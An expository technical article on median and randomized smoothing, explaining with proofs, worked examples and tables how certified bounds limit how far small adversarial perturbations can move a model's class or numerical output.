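# Median smoothing: certified bounds on model outputs under adversarial perturbation, and their use in detection and defence

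## Adversarial examples and smoothing by majority vote

Median smoothing limits how far someone can push a machine-learning model's numerical output by making small changes to its input. It runs the model on many copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and outputs the median result. The spread of the results gives a lower and an upper limit, and a proof shows that no change to the input below a chosen size can move the median outside them. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced the technique for object detectors, which draw labelled boxes around the cars, people and dogs in a picture. Other researchers have since applied it to scores that flag abnormal inputs, to ratings of image quality and to controllers.

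"Median smoothing" is also the name of an older image-processing filter that replaces each pixel with the median of the pixels around it. Feature squeezing, a method from research on attacks, uses this filter, but the filter comes with no guarantee. The technique of Chiang and colleagues instead takes the median of the model's outputs. "Detection" in their title means finding objects in an image, not spotting that someone has tampered with it.

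The proof behind median smoothing takes its main step from an older technique for classifiers, in which the noisy copies vote on a label.

### Adversarial examples and the size of a perturbation

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gives a wrong output. To a person, an altered picture usually looks the same as the original. Adversarial examples are not hard to make. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that attackers typically use the same kind of gradient descent that trains the model, but adjust the input instead of the model's weights. In *Beyond Classification* (2025), a standard attack of this kind reduced an undefended classifier's accuracy from 94.9% to zero. Models that output numbers are also vulnerable. The same attack raised the error from 0.55 to 6.4 in a model that estimates depth from photographs.

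A guarantee about slight changes to an image requires a measure of their size, usually the Euclidean, or l2, norm. An image is a list of numbers, one for each pixel in each colour channel, here on a scale from 0 to 1. A perturbation δ is a list of changes to those numbers, and its size ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget ε is the largest size that a guarantee covers.

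On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, a perturbation of size 1.0 could change one pixel by 255, ten pixels by 80, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8 (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, 2019). Researchers most often quote the benchmark figure for size 0.5, which allows changes half as large. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a perturbation of that size changes each colour value by about a third of one brightness step.

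Many real attacks exceed such a budget. A sticker that covers 50 by 50 pixels and changes every value under it by 100 steps has an l2 size of about 34. Slightly rotating or shifting a picture also changes many pixel values, and Cullen and colleagues note that guarantees of this type are unlikely to cover such changes.

### Defences with and without a proof

Most defences are empirical, meaning that researchers test them against known attacks and report how often they hold. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues considered adversarial training the most successful of these. It generates adversarial examples while the model is learning and adds them to the training data. But withstanding the known attacks doesn't show that a defence will withstand others. Cullen and colleagues recount how adversarial training made single-step attacks less effective, how attackers then switched to attacks with several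 steps, and how the next defence, defensive distillation, was also defeated.

A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the decision, whatever method the attacker uses. The certified radius of an input is the largest perturbation size for which this can be proved. Most certificates are conservative, so the method may fail to certify an input even when no adversarial example exists nearby.

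Some certification methods compute bounds through the network layer by layer. Others restrict the network's Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which its output can change as the input changes. In 2019 none of these methods worked on networks large enough for ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes. Randomized smoothing did, because it only requires running the model, without analysing its internal computations.

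### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing replaces a model's output with a summary of its outputs on noisy copies of the input. For a classifier, the summary is the most frequent class, and the method is called majority-vote smoothing. The original classifier is called the base model, f, and the procedure for an input x is as follows.

1. Choose a noise level σ, the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise that goes onto each number in the input.
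2. Make many copies of x and add fresh noise to each.
3. Run f on every copy and record the class.
4. Return the class that came up most often.

With σ = 0.25, the noise moves a typical pixel value by about 64 brightness steps. Over a whole 224 by 224 colour image, it has an l2 size of around 97, nearly two hundred times the size of a perturbation of 0.5. Cohen and colleagues suggest picturing the large random changes as drowning out the small adversarial one.

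Others had proposed the method before them and proved weaker guarantees for it. Their own theorem gives the exact radius. Let p_A be the probability that f assigns a noisy copy of x to the most frequent class, A, and let p_B be the probability of the runner-up. Then the vote still returns A for every perturbation smaller than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal value falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For example, about 90% of standard normal values fall below 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28.

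With only two classes, p_B equals 1 − p_A and the formula shrinks to

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The short form is also safe with more than two classes, as long as p_A is above one half, because the runner-up cannot have more than the remaining probability. Researchers mostly use it for that reason. With p_A = 0.9 and σ = 0.25, the short form gives a certified radius of 0.25 × 1.28, or 0.32. If the runner-up is known to have only 5% of the votes and other classes share the rest, the longer formula gives 0.37.

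Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) describes the common practice of running f on 10,000 to 100,000 noisy copies of the input, counting the votes, and using a lower confidence bound on p_A in the formula instead of the raw share. The certificate therefore holds with high probability, often set at 99.9%, but not with certainty. If the lower bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains.

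### Why the theorem holds

The noisy copies of x form a round cloud centred on x, and the noisy copies of an altered input x + δ form an identical cloud centred on x + δ. When the distance between the centres is small compared with σ, the two clouds overlap heavily. Because f gives the same output for a point in the overlap whichever cloud it came from, the vote shares at the two centres cannot differ by much, whatever f is. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) uses this overlap to derive limits on the vote share at x + δ from only the share at x and the distance between the centres.

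To find out how far the share can drop, Cohen and colleagues look for the worst case. Among all the classifiers that assign 90% of the cloud around x to class A, which one loses the most votes when the cloud moves by δ? An argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result on the best test for telling two distributions apart, picks it out. It is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with A on the near side and another class beyond. For this classifier only the noise along the direction of δ matters, and along any single direction the noise is an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation σ. The boundary sits at a distance of σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A) from x. After the move, the share of A is

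Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

In the running example, the share starts at 90%. It can fall to 81% under a perturbation of size 0.1, to 68% at 0.2, and to 50% at 0.32, where the guarantee ends. The formula has no term for the number of pixels because the worst case depends only on the noise in the direction of the perturbation.

The flat classifier also shows that the theorem's radius R cannot be increased without knowing more about f than its vote shares. This classifier is consistent with those vote shares, and its vote flips just beyond R.

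### What a certified vote leaves open

A certificate applies to the input the classifier receives, which may already be an adversarial example. Cullen and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately useless classifier that returns the same class with a vote share of 0.75 for every input. Every input therefore gets a certificate, with a radius of 0.17 if σ is 0.25, whether or not that class is correct.

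If a defender knows that the attacker can move an image by at most ε, and the received image has a certified radius larger than ε, then the clean original also lies within that radius and would have received the same label. An attack therefore cannot have changed the label. The defender still does not know whether the label is correct or whether there was an attack, and the second uncertainty matters when smoothing is used to detect adversarial inputs.

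### Certified accuracy from 2019 to 2026

Researchers compare these defences by certified accuracy at a given radius, which is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least that large. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues reached 49% on ImageNet at radius 0.5, using noise with σ = 0.25. Without attacks, the same classifier labelled 67% of images correctly. More noise allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy. At σ = 1.0, certified accuracy was 12% at radius 3.0, and accuracy without attacks fell to 44%.

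Smoothing works poorly unless the base model can recognise very grainy images. Lin and colleagues used σ = 0.5 to smooth an ImageNet classifier trained only on clean photographs, and it labelled 0.4% of images correctly. Training with noise raised this to 56.5%. The theorem holds for both classifiers, but the first makes almost no correct predictions to certify.

Two papers in 2022 avoided the retraining by putting a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, in front of an ordinary classifier. The theorem assumes nothing about f, so the denoiser and classifier together can count as the base model. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, certified 71% at radius 0.5 with off-the-shelf models. *DensePure* (2022) raised the figure to 77.8% by denoising each noisy copy 40 times and taking a majority vote over the 40 results.

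Figures from 2025 and 2026 are lower, but mostly not because the methods got worse. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) re-ran both diffusion methods with five votes instead of 40 and a smaller classifier, which had 81% accuracy on clean images, compared with 88.6% for the classifier in *DensePure*. The method of Carlini and colleagues then scored 61.0% and *DensePure* 64.6%. This suggests that a good part of the rise since 2019 came from better image classifiers. Lei and colleagues' own model, which denoises and classifies in one step, reached 64.0%. They tested on 500 images, so gaps of a point or two mean little.

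They did reduce the computing time. Their model took 1 minute 41 seconds to certify one image, while the re-run of *DensePure* took 52 minutes. Even plain smoothing is slow. *RRISE* (2026) puts the computing time for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images at over 1,500 GPU-hours, with up to 100,000 noisy copies of each image.

Much of the other recent work tries to avoid the sampling, which changes the guarantees. Lin and colleagues replace the noisy copies with an analytic approximation, which takes 10.8 seconds per image against 123.5 for the ordinary vote. Their confidence bound covers sampling from the approximation but not the approximation's error. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) computes a radius from an estimated Lipschitz constant, and if the estimate is too low, the radius is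 too large. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds a limit on the Lipschitz constant into the network. Its certificates hold with certainty and need no noisy copies, but at radius 1.0 they cover far fewer images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) still uses denoising and voting, and does comparatively well at that radius.

| Work | Certified at radius 0.5 | Certified at radius 1.0 | Basis of the radius |
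|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 37% | vote |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71% | 54.3% | vote after denoising |
| *DensePure*, 2022 | 77.8% | 67.0% | vote after denoising |
| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | 64.0% | 51.2% | vote |
| *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, 2025 | 60% | 57% | vote after denoising |
| Hu and colleagues, 2026 | – | 22.4% | built-in Lipschitz limit |
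| Lin and colleagues, 2026 | 58.2% | 46.5% | approximation of the vote |
| Emmanouilidis and colleagues, 2026 | – | 45.7% | estimated Lipschitz constant |

The 2022 result still leads this list, though a higher figure may exist elsewhere. Emmanouilidis and colleagues also rank *DensePure* first at radii 1.0 and 2.0 in their own comparison of May 2026. On ImageNet, the best published systems listed here give no correct certified answer for more than a fifth of images at radius 0.5, and a third at radius 1.0.

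### Outputs that are numbers

Smoothing by majority vote depends on the model giving the same answer for many noisy copies. A model that outputs a number rarely does that. For example, if a depth model returns 2.013, 2.017 and 1.998 metres for three noisy copies, each value gets one vote and there is no winner. Rounding to the nearest ten centimetres would create repeats, but the vote would ignore the fact that 2.0 is closer to 2.1 than to 90. A tiny change in a value would also change its vote whenever it crossed a rounding boundary.

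The form of the guarantee is also wrong for numerical outputs. Within a certified radius, the answer stays exactly the same, but a number can be expected to change a little under any perturbation, and a user wants to know by how much. Chiang and colleagues faced this problem with object detectors, which output the coordinates of box corners, so many standard defences for classifiers do not readily carry over. They needed an interval that would contain each coordinate under perturbation.

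The theorem about votes can still help bound a numerical output. For any threshold, the model's output on each noisy copy either falls below it or doesn't. The formula for the worst-case share therefore limits how much the proportion of outputs below the threshold can change under a perturbation of a given size.

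## How the median differs from a vote and from an average

Percentile smoothing starts from a proportion, such as 50%, and returns the threshold that has that proportion of the noisy outputs below it, rather than fixing a threshold and measuring the proportion below it.

### Percentile smoothing

Let G be the Gaussian noise, so that f(x + G) is the base model's output on a random noisy copy of x. The p-th percentile of this output is, roughly, the number it falls below with probability p. Chiang and colleagues write the smoothed model as h_p and define it in two versions:

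underlined h_p(x) = sup { y : P[f(x + G) ≤ y] ≤ p }

overlined h_p(x) = inf { y : P[f(x + G) ≤ y] ≥ p }

Here sup means the upper end of a set and inf the lower end. For most continuous outputs the two versions give the same number, because the probability rises steadily and passes p at a single point. They differ when the probability stays at exactly p over a range of values. For example, if half the noisy copies give 0 and half give 1, then P[f(x + G) ≤ y] is 50% for every y from 0 up to 1, so at p = 50% the sup version is 1 and the inf version is 0.

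Chiang and colleagues use the underlined version for lower limits and the overlined version for upper limits. This notation is easy to misread because the underlined version is the larger number wherever the two differ. They differ mainly for discrete outputs, such as labels and counts, but can also differ for continuous outputs that fall into two separate groups with exactly a fraction p in the lower group.

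Median smoothing is the case p = 50%. For every perturbation within the budget ε, the median stays between the percentiles Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) of the outputs on noisy copies of the original input, as the proof further on will show. Chiang and colleagues set ε = 0.36 and σ = 0.25 in their main experiments, so ε/σ is 1.44 and the limits are the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. Running the model on enough noisy copies and sorting the outputs gives close estimates of both.

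### Medians and votes

With two classes coded 0 and 1, the median and the majority vote agree. If more than half the copies return 1, the middle value of the sorted list is 1.

*Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) uses this agreement to turn guarantees for votes into guarantees for numbers. It deals with poisoning, where an attacker tampers with the training data instead of the input. Many models each predict a number, and the final prediction is the median. To check whether an attacker can push the median above some limit, the method counts each prediction as a vote for either "at most the limit" or "above it". The median exceeds the limit only if the second group wins, so any certificate for the two-class vote is also a certificate for the median. A median therefore behaves like a series of two-class votes,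 one for every possible limit. The paper notes that the same reduction works for randomized smoothing.

With three or more classes, the median and the vote can disagree. Suppose the model returns class 1 for 40% of the noisy copies, class 2 for 20% and class 3 for 40%. In the sorted list, the 1s fill the first 40% of the places and the 3s fill the last 40%, so the median is 2, the class that the model returned least often. The vote is a tie between 1 and 3, and a slight lead for either would decide it.

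The median also depends on how the classes are numbered. If classes 2 and 3 swap numbers, the list has 40% ones, 40% twos and 20% threes. The median is still 2, but 2 now stands for the class that used to be 3. Any numbering of cats, trucks and bicycles is arbitrary, so a method for labels shouldn't depend on it. The vote of Cohen and colleagues doesn't, because it depends only on which class is most probable.

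Chiang and colleagues nevertheless smooth class labels with the median, treating a box's label as a fifth number beside its four corner coordinates. This does less harm than the example suggests, because they count a label as certified only if its lower and upper limits coincide. At ε/σ = 1.44, the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles must be the same label, so at least 85% of the noisy copies must have returned it. A class with that large a share wins the vote and is also the median under any numbering. If a label is not certified, the smoothed detector can output a class that few of the noisy copies supported.

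Voting also has a weakness, because it ignores how confident the classifier is. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) point out in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* that a vote counts the same whether the classifier's confidence is 51% or 99%. If 95% of the copies vote for one class, the certified radius is large even if the classifier was barely confident on any of them. Kumar and colleagues average the confidence scores instead of counting votes, and a median of the scores would also keep this information. Smoothing usually takes the most likely label for classes and the median for continuous values, as *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (2024) describes.

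### Bounding an average by its range

An average is the more obvious summary for numbers, and researchers used it before the median. Mean smoothing returns g(x), the expected value of f(x + G). *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) averaged a classifier's class probabilities to attack the classifier. An average changes gradually, so attackers can follow its gradient, whereas the output of a vote jumps from one class to another, which makes it difficult to search directly for adversarial examples.

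They also proved a limit on how fast such an average can change when every output lies between 0 and 1. Chiang and colleagues rescaled it for outputs between any lower limit l and upper limit u. Let m = (g(x) − l)/(u − l), which is the position of the average within the range, as a fraction. Then for every perturbation δ of size at most ε,

l + (u − l) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) − ε/σ) ≤ g(x + δ) ≤ l + (u − l) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) + ε/σ).

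The Φ terms are the same worst-case shares as in the theorem about votes. The formula treats an average that lies a fraction m of the way from l to u as if a share m of the noisy copies had returned u and the rest had returned l. A model that outputs u on one side of a flat boundary and l on the other, like the worst-case classifier for votes, reaches the limit.

In an image 640 pixels wide, a horizontal coordinate of a box has l = 0 and u = 640. If its average over the noisy copies is 320 and ε/σ is 1.44, then m is one half, Φ⁻¹(m) is 0, and the lower limit is 640 × Φ(−1.44), or about 48. The upper limit is about 592, so the certificate guarantees only that the edge of the box will stay within the middle 85% of the picture.

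Now suppose the noisy outputs follow a normal distribution around 320 with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The median is also 320. The 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles of a normal distribution lie 1.44 standard deviations from its centre, so the limits on the median are 320 ± 7.2. The guaranteed interval is 14.4 pixels wide instead of 544.

### Three faults of the range-based bound

Chiang and colleagues list three weaknesses of mean smoothing with this bound. One is that the bound's width depends on where the average lies. If the average in the example is 64 instead of 320, the limits are 2 and 360. If it is 6.4, near the edge of the picture, they are 0 and 120. Objects in the middle of the picture get the weakest guarantee even if the detector is equally steady everywhere, and Chiang and colleagues warn that this favours attacks on the middle of the range. The bound also depends on the chosen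 range. If the picture is 1,280 pixels wide and the average is still 320, the limits become 22 and 996, although the model's outputs have not changed.

The second weakness is that the formula depends only on the average of the distribution, not its shape, so outputs that cluster tightly around 320 get the same limits as outputs scattered across the picture. Kumar and colleagues give the extreme case of a classifier that gives a class the score 0.55 on every noisy copy, so that no perturbation can change the average. But the range-based bound must also hold for a classifier that scores 1 on 55% of the copies and 0 on the rest, so it guarantees an average above one half only up to a radius of 0.13σ.

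Outliers also distort the average itself. Statisticians measure this by the breakdown point, the share of values that someone must alter to move a summary arbitrarily far. Hammoudeh and Lowd cite a breakdown point of 0 for the mean, since altering a single value is enough, and 50% for the median. *Stochastic BIQA* (2024), which smooths a model that rates image quality, attributes the greater robustness of median smoothing to the mean's greater sensitivity to outliers.

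A few variations of the 640-pixel example show that the median's limits are less resistant than the median itself. All use ε/σ = 1.44 and exact probabilities, without sampling error. "Near 320" means a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5.

| Noisy outputs | Average | Range-based limits on the average | Median | Limits on the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All near 320 | 320 | 48 to 592 | 320 | 313 to 327 |
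| 95% near 320, 5% at 640 | 336 | 54 to 597 | 320 | 313 to 330 |
| 90% near 320, 10% at 640 | 352 | 60 to 602 | 321 | 313 to 640 |
| Half at 0, half at 640 | 320 | 48 to 592 | 0 or 640 | 0 to 640 |

With 5% of the outputs at the far edge, the average moves to 336, where the model almost never puts the box. The median and its limits hardly move. With 10% at the far edge, the 92.5th percentile is itself an outlier, and the upper limit jumps to 640. At this ratio of ε to σ, the certificate remains useful on each side as long as no more than 7.5% of the outputs are outliers on that side. A larger perturbation budget lowers this share. In the last row, the median does worse than the average. A slight perturbation can change which of the two groups of outputs is larger and move the median from one edge of the picture to the other, while the average changes gradually.

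The third weakness is that averaging blurs discrete outputs. If a model counts cars and half the noisy copies give 2 and half give 3, the average is 2.5 cars. The average of class labels 1 and 3 is 2, which may be an unrelated class. Chiang and colleagues also show the effect on a continuous function. In their example, averaging pulls the outputs towards a common value, overestimating the function at one point and underestimating it at another, while the median stays closer to the original function.

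In *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026) describe a case where blurring could be dangerous. A self-driving car predicts the path of another car at a junction, which will either turn left in front of it or wait for it to pass. The average of the predicted paths matches neither manoeuvre. If one manoeuvre is clearly more frequent among the predictions, the median of a single coordinate reflects that one and discards the other. If they are almost equally frequent, the limits on the median span both, as in the last row of the table.

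### Why the median needs no limits on the output

The range-based bound on the average gives no information unless l and u are finite. Chiang and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose noisy outputs follow a standard normal distribution, which has no largest or smallest value. The median still stays within ±ε/σ, or ±1.44 in the running example.

An average needs such a limit because a perturbation can make rare, extreme outputs more common. Suppose a model gives an enormous output on one noisy copy in a thousand. By the formula for worst-case shares, a perturbation with ε/σ = 1.44 can raise that proportion to Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.001) + 1.44), or about 5%. If the enormous output is 100,000, its contribution to the average rises from 100 to almost 5,000, and a larger output would cause a larger change. Without a limit on the output, or some other information about rare values, the average can change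 by any amount. The size of these outputs does not affect the median, because they stay at the top of the sorted list and 5% of the list is too little to reach the middle.

The proof for the median doesn't require the model's outputs to lie within a fixed range either, because it only bounds the proportion of outputs below a threshold, and that proportion is between 0 and 1 for any model.

In practice the range is often unknown. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, certify game-playing agents that choose actions using a network that estimates the future reward of each action. To certify the choice of action, they average these estimates over noisy copies of what the agent observes, which requires knowing the smallest and largest values the network can output. They estimate these limits from a finite set of game states and clip any output outside them, neither of which would be necessary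 with a median.

In the same work, Wu and colleagues compare the average and the median directly, using the total reward an agent collects over a game while an attacker perturbs every observation. On the Atari games Pong and Freeway, the lower limit on the median reward was "much tighter" than the one on the average. Part of the difference comes from their formula for the average, which multiplies the perturbation size by the steepest slope that the range permits. Their value for this slope is twice the limit from the stronger result of Salman and colleagues. In the 640-pixel example, their formula would give 320 ± 735, which is wider than the picture.

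### A median is an output the model gave

The median of a list with an odd number of values is one of those values. For an even number, many people take the midpoint between the two middle values, which the model may never have returned. Hammoudeh and Lowd avoid this by choosing an odd number of predictions. Chiang and colleagues always take a single value from the sorted list, so their smoothed coordinate is a real output of the base model whether the number of copies is odd or even.

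The median preserves the meaning of a discrete output. If the reward in a game is the number of rounds won, for example, the median reward is a number of rounds that the agent won in one of the noisy games. Wu and colleagues count it as an advantage that the certified limit on the median is also such a number. They note that an agent is less likely to attain the certified limit on the average reward in practice.

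The property holds for one number at a time. A box has four coordinates, and median smoothing sorts each separately. Suppose the model's boxes for three noisy copies of an image have left and right edges at 10 and 60, at 20 and 40, and at 30 and 50. The median left edge is 20 and the median right edge is 50, but none of the three boxes runs from 20 to 50. Chiang and colleagues write that when the model predicts two distinct boxes, the median selects one of them instead of averaging them. That is true if one of the two has a majority. With three or more distinct boxes, the result can combine edges from different ones.

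### How much of the advantage belongs to the median

The difference between 544 pixels and 14.4 pixels comes mostly from how much information each bound uses. The range-based bound uses only the average of the noisy outputs, together with l and u. No tighter bound is possible from those three numbers, but running the model on thousands of noisy copies provides much more information. The median's limits use two percentiles of the output distribution, and bounds on an average can also use the distribution's shape.

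Kumar and colleagues do so by applying the worst-case share at many thresholds and adding up the results. With enough samples, their method would give the average in the 640-pixel example the same limits as the median, 320 ± 7.2. Their method still requires a finite range, but *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (Zhang and Frank, 2026) removes this requirement by using the variance of the outputs and the gradient of the average. The median still has the advantages of resistance to outliers and discrete outputs, but its limits are not generally narrower than those from these methods.

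Averaging is also still used. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) averages traffic predictions to smooth them. Figueiredo and colleagues describe a family of summaries that discard a fraction α of the outputs at each end of the sorted list and average the rest. The result is the mean when α = 0 and approaches the median as α approaches one half.

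## The certified bound and its proof

Chiang and colleagues prove the guarantee for every percentile p. Suppose an attacker changes x to x + δ, where ‖δ‖ is smaller than ε. Define two other percentiles:

p_low = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ)

p_high = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ)

The lemma is then

h_{p_low}(x) ≤ h_p(x + δ) ≤ h_{p_high}(x),

with the underlined version of h on the left and the overlined version on the right. Both outer terms depend only on the original input, so a defender doesn't need to try any perturbations.

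For the median, Φ⁻¹(p) is 0, which leaves Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ). Chiang and colleagues tried four budgets with σ = 0.25:

| Budget ε | ε/σ | Lower limit on the median | Upper limit on the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 34.5th percentile | 65.5th percentile |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 15.9th | 84.1th |
| 0.36 | 1.44 | 7.5th | 92.5th |
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.3rd | 97.7th |

At ε = 1.0 the limits would be the 0.003rd and 99.997th percentiles, so about three noisy outputs in 100,000 would lie beyond each. The percentiles depend only on the ratio ε/σ, so more noise brings both closer to the median. But more noise usually also spreads out the outputs, so the limits themselves don't necessarily get closer together.

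### From a number to a share

The proof starts by choosing a threshold t and replacing the model's output with an indicator, which is 1 if the output is at most t and 0 otherwise. The average of the indicator over the noise is the share of noisy copies with an output of at most t. Call this share s(x). The model's output can be any number, but the indicator always lies between 0 and 1, and Salman and colleagues had already proved how fast the smoothed value of such a function can change:

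|Φ⁻¹(s(x + δ)) − Φ⁻¹(s(x))| ≤ ‖δ‖/σ.

Φ⁻¹(s) is Lipschitz with constant 1/σ. The worst-case share in the theorem about votes expresses the same fact, but Salman and colleagues derive it from the slope of s. For simplicity, we take σ = 1 and let u be a unit vector.

1. The slope of s in the direction u equals the average, over the noise G, of the indicator multiplied by G·u, the component of the noise along u.
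2. Fix the share s and ask which noisy copies the indicator should count to make this average as large as possible. It should count those with the largest components along u. If it counted one with a small component and left out one with a larger component, swapping the two would raise the average and leave the share unchanged.
3. The steepest case is therefore a flat boundary at right angles to u. The slope there is φ(Φ⁻¹(s)), where φ is the height of the standard bell curve.
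4. By the chain rule, the slope of Φ⁻¹(s) is the slope of s divided by φ(Φ⁻¹(s)), so it is at most 1. Over a distance ‖δ‖, Φ⁻¹(s) changes by at most ‖δ‖. For a general noise level, the limit is ‖δ‖/σ.

Salman and colleagues also prove a simpler limit, under which the share itself changes by at most 0.8 · ‖δ‖/σ. This limit is too weak here because it gives no bounds on the median once ε/σ exceeds 0.63. At ε/σ = 1.44, it would allow a share to change by more than 100 percentage points. The stronger limit still works at larger budgets because shares close to 0 or 1 change slowly. The steepest possible slope, per unit of ‖δ‖/σ, is 0.40 at a share of 50% but only 0.18 at 90%.

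### From the share back to a percentile

For the upper limit, let t be the p_high percentile of the outputs at x. The share s(x) of those outputs that are at most t is at least p_high, so Φ⁻¹(s(x)) is at least Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ. The perturbation lowers this by at most ‖δ‖/σ, which is less than ε/σ, so Φ⁻¹(s(x + δ)) is greater than Φ⁻¹(p). More than a share p of the outputs at x + δ is therefore at most t, so the p-th percentile at x + δ is also at most t.

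When Chiang and colleagues bound the median in their main experiments, 92.5% of the outputs at x are at most t. After the perturbation, more than 50% of the outputs are still at most t, so the median is also at most t.

The same argument gives the lower limit. For any t below the p_low percentile at x, the share of outputs at x that are at most t is no more than p_low, and this share remains below p after the perturbation. The p-th percentile at x + δ is therefore at least t. Since this holds for every such t, the percentile is at least h_{p_low}(x).

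The lemma requires a perturbation strictly smaller than ε because of ties. At exactly ε, a share could equal p, and for discrete outputs the underlined and overlined versions of h_p would then differ. Each limit would still hold for its own version, but not necessarily for the other.

Like the theorem about votes, the lemma assumes nothing about f. The model's output may even be random, because Salman and colleagues' result applies to any function with values between 0 and 1, including a probability.

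### A band around the whole distribution

The argument about shares works for every threshold, so it limits the whole distribution of the outputs and not only its median. Let F_x(t) be the share of noisy outputs at x that are at most t. For every t and every perturbation within the budget,

Φ(Φ⁻¹(F_x(t)) − ε/σ) ≤ F_{x+δ}(t) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(F_x(t)) + ε/σ).

On a plot of Φ⁻¹(F_x(t)) against t, the perturbed curve stays within a vertical distance of ε/σ from the original. The limits for five percentiles at ε/σ = 1.44 are as follows.

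| Percentile after the perturbation | Lower limit, as a percentile before it | Upper limit, as a percentile before it |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.3rd | 56.3rd |
| 25th | 1.7th | 77.8th |
| 50th | 7.5th | 92.5th |
| 75th | 22.2nd | 98.3rd |
| 90th | 43.7th | 99.7th |

The same noisy copies also give bounds on other quantities. For example, if 20% of a monitor's noisy outputs lie above its alarm threshold, a perturbation can only change that share to a value between 1% and 73%.

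A defender who can choose the percentile can also strengthen one bound by weakening the other. The 90th percentile can't fall below the original 43.7th, so it gives a much better guarantee than the median does against an attacker who wants to lower a score. But its upper bound depends on the highest 0.3% of the outputs.

### A linear model reaches the limits

If the model is linear, f(z) = w·z + b, its noisy outputs follow a normal distribution centred on f(x) with standard deviation σ‖w‖. The limits on the median lie ε/σ standard deviations on either side of f(x), so σ cancels and the limits are f(x) ± ε‖w‖. A perturbation of size ε in the direction of w raises every noisy output by exactly ε‖w‖, which moves the median to the upper limit.

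In the earlier example of a box edge near pixel 320, the noisy outputs had a standard deviation of 5 pixels. With σ = 0.25, a linear model would produce this spread if its output changed by up to 20 pixels per unit of perturbation. A perturbation of 0.36 would then move the edge by up to 7.2 pixels, which is the certified limit. Cohen and colleagues prove the equivalent result for votes, showing that smoothing leaves a two-class linear classifier unchanged and that the certified radius equals the true distance to its decision boundary.

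The same is true for outputs that don't follow a normal distribution. For any distribution of outputs at x, one can construct a function that reproduces it exactly and whose outputs rise along a chosen direction. Moving x by ε in that direction then brings every percentile to its upper limit at once. Kumar and colleagues describe a worst case of this kind, in which the output changes in steps along the perturbation. A tighter bound on the median therefore requires information about how the outputs depend on the noise, since even perfect knowledge of the output distribution is not enough.

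### Why the bound can be loose for a real network

The worst case requires all the variation in the outputs to come from one direction of the noise. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the noise has as many independent directions. If the output depends a little on many of them, a single small perturbation can exploit only a fraction of the variation.

In an extreme case, the certificate allows for a shift nearly 400 times as large as the one that occurs. Suppose the output is the squared l2 distance between the noisy copy and x, which depends on the strength of the noise but not on its direction. For an image of this size, with σ = 0.25, the outputs have a standard deviation of about 34. A perturbation of 0.36 raises the typical output by 0.13, or 0.004 standard deviations, while the certificate allows for 1.44 standard deviations.

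The gradient of the average, which Zhang and Frank use in their bound, provides some of the missing information. Let V be the variance of the noisy outputs, g the length of the gradient and r = ε/σ. The average can then change by at most

εg + √(V − σ²g²) · √(e^(r²) − 1 − r²).

The term σ²g² is the part of the variance that a linear trend explains. For a linear model it equals V, so the limit is just εg. If the outputs have a standard deviation of 5 pixels but no linear trend at x, the formula gives a limit of 0.6 pixels for ε = 0.10 and σ = 0.25. If the outputs are normally distributed, the limit from their distribution alone is 2.0 pixels. At ε = 0.36 the formula's limit is the looser of the two, at 11 pixels compared with 7.2, because its exponential term grows quickly and it does not use the shape of the distribution. The gradient therefore helps most when the budget is small compared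 with the noise.

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) instead assumes that the base classifier is itself Lipschitz and derives a new certified radius from this assumption. It uses the radius to explain why smoothed classifiers withstand attacks better than their certificates guarantee. The new radius is valid only if the network satisfies the assumption, whereas the percentile lemma assumes nothing about the network.

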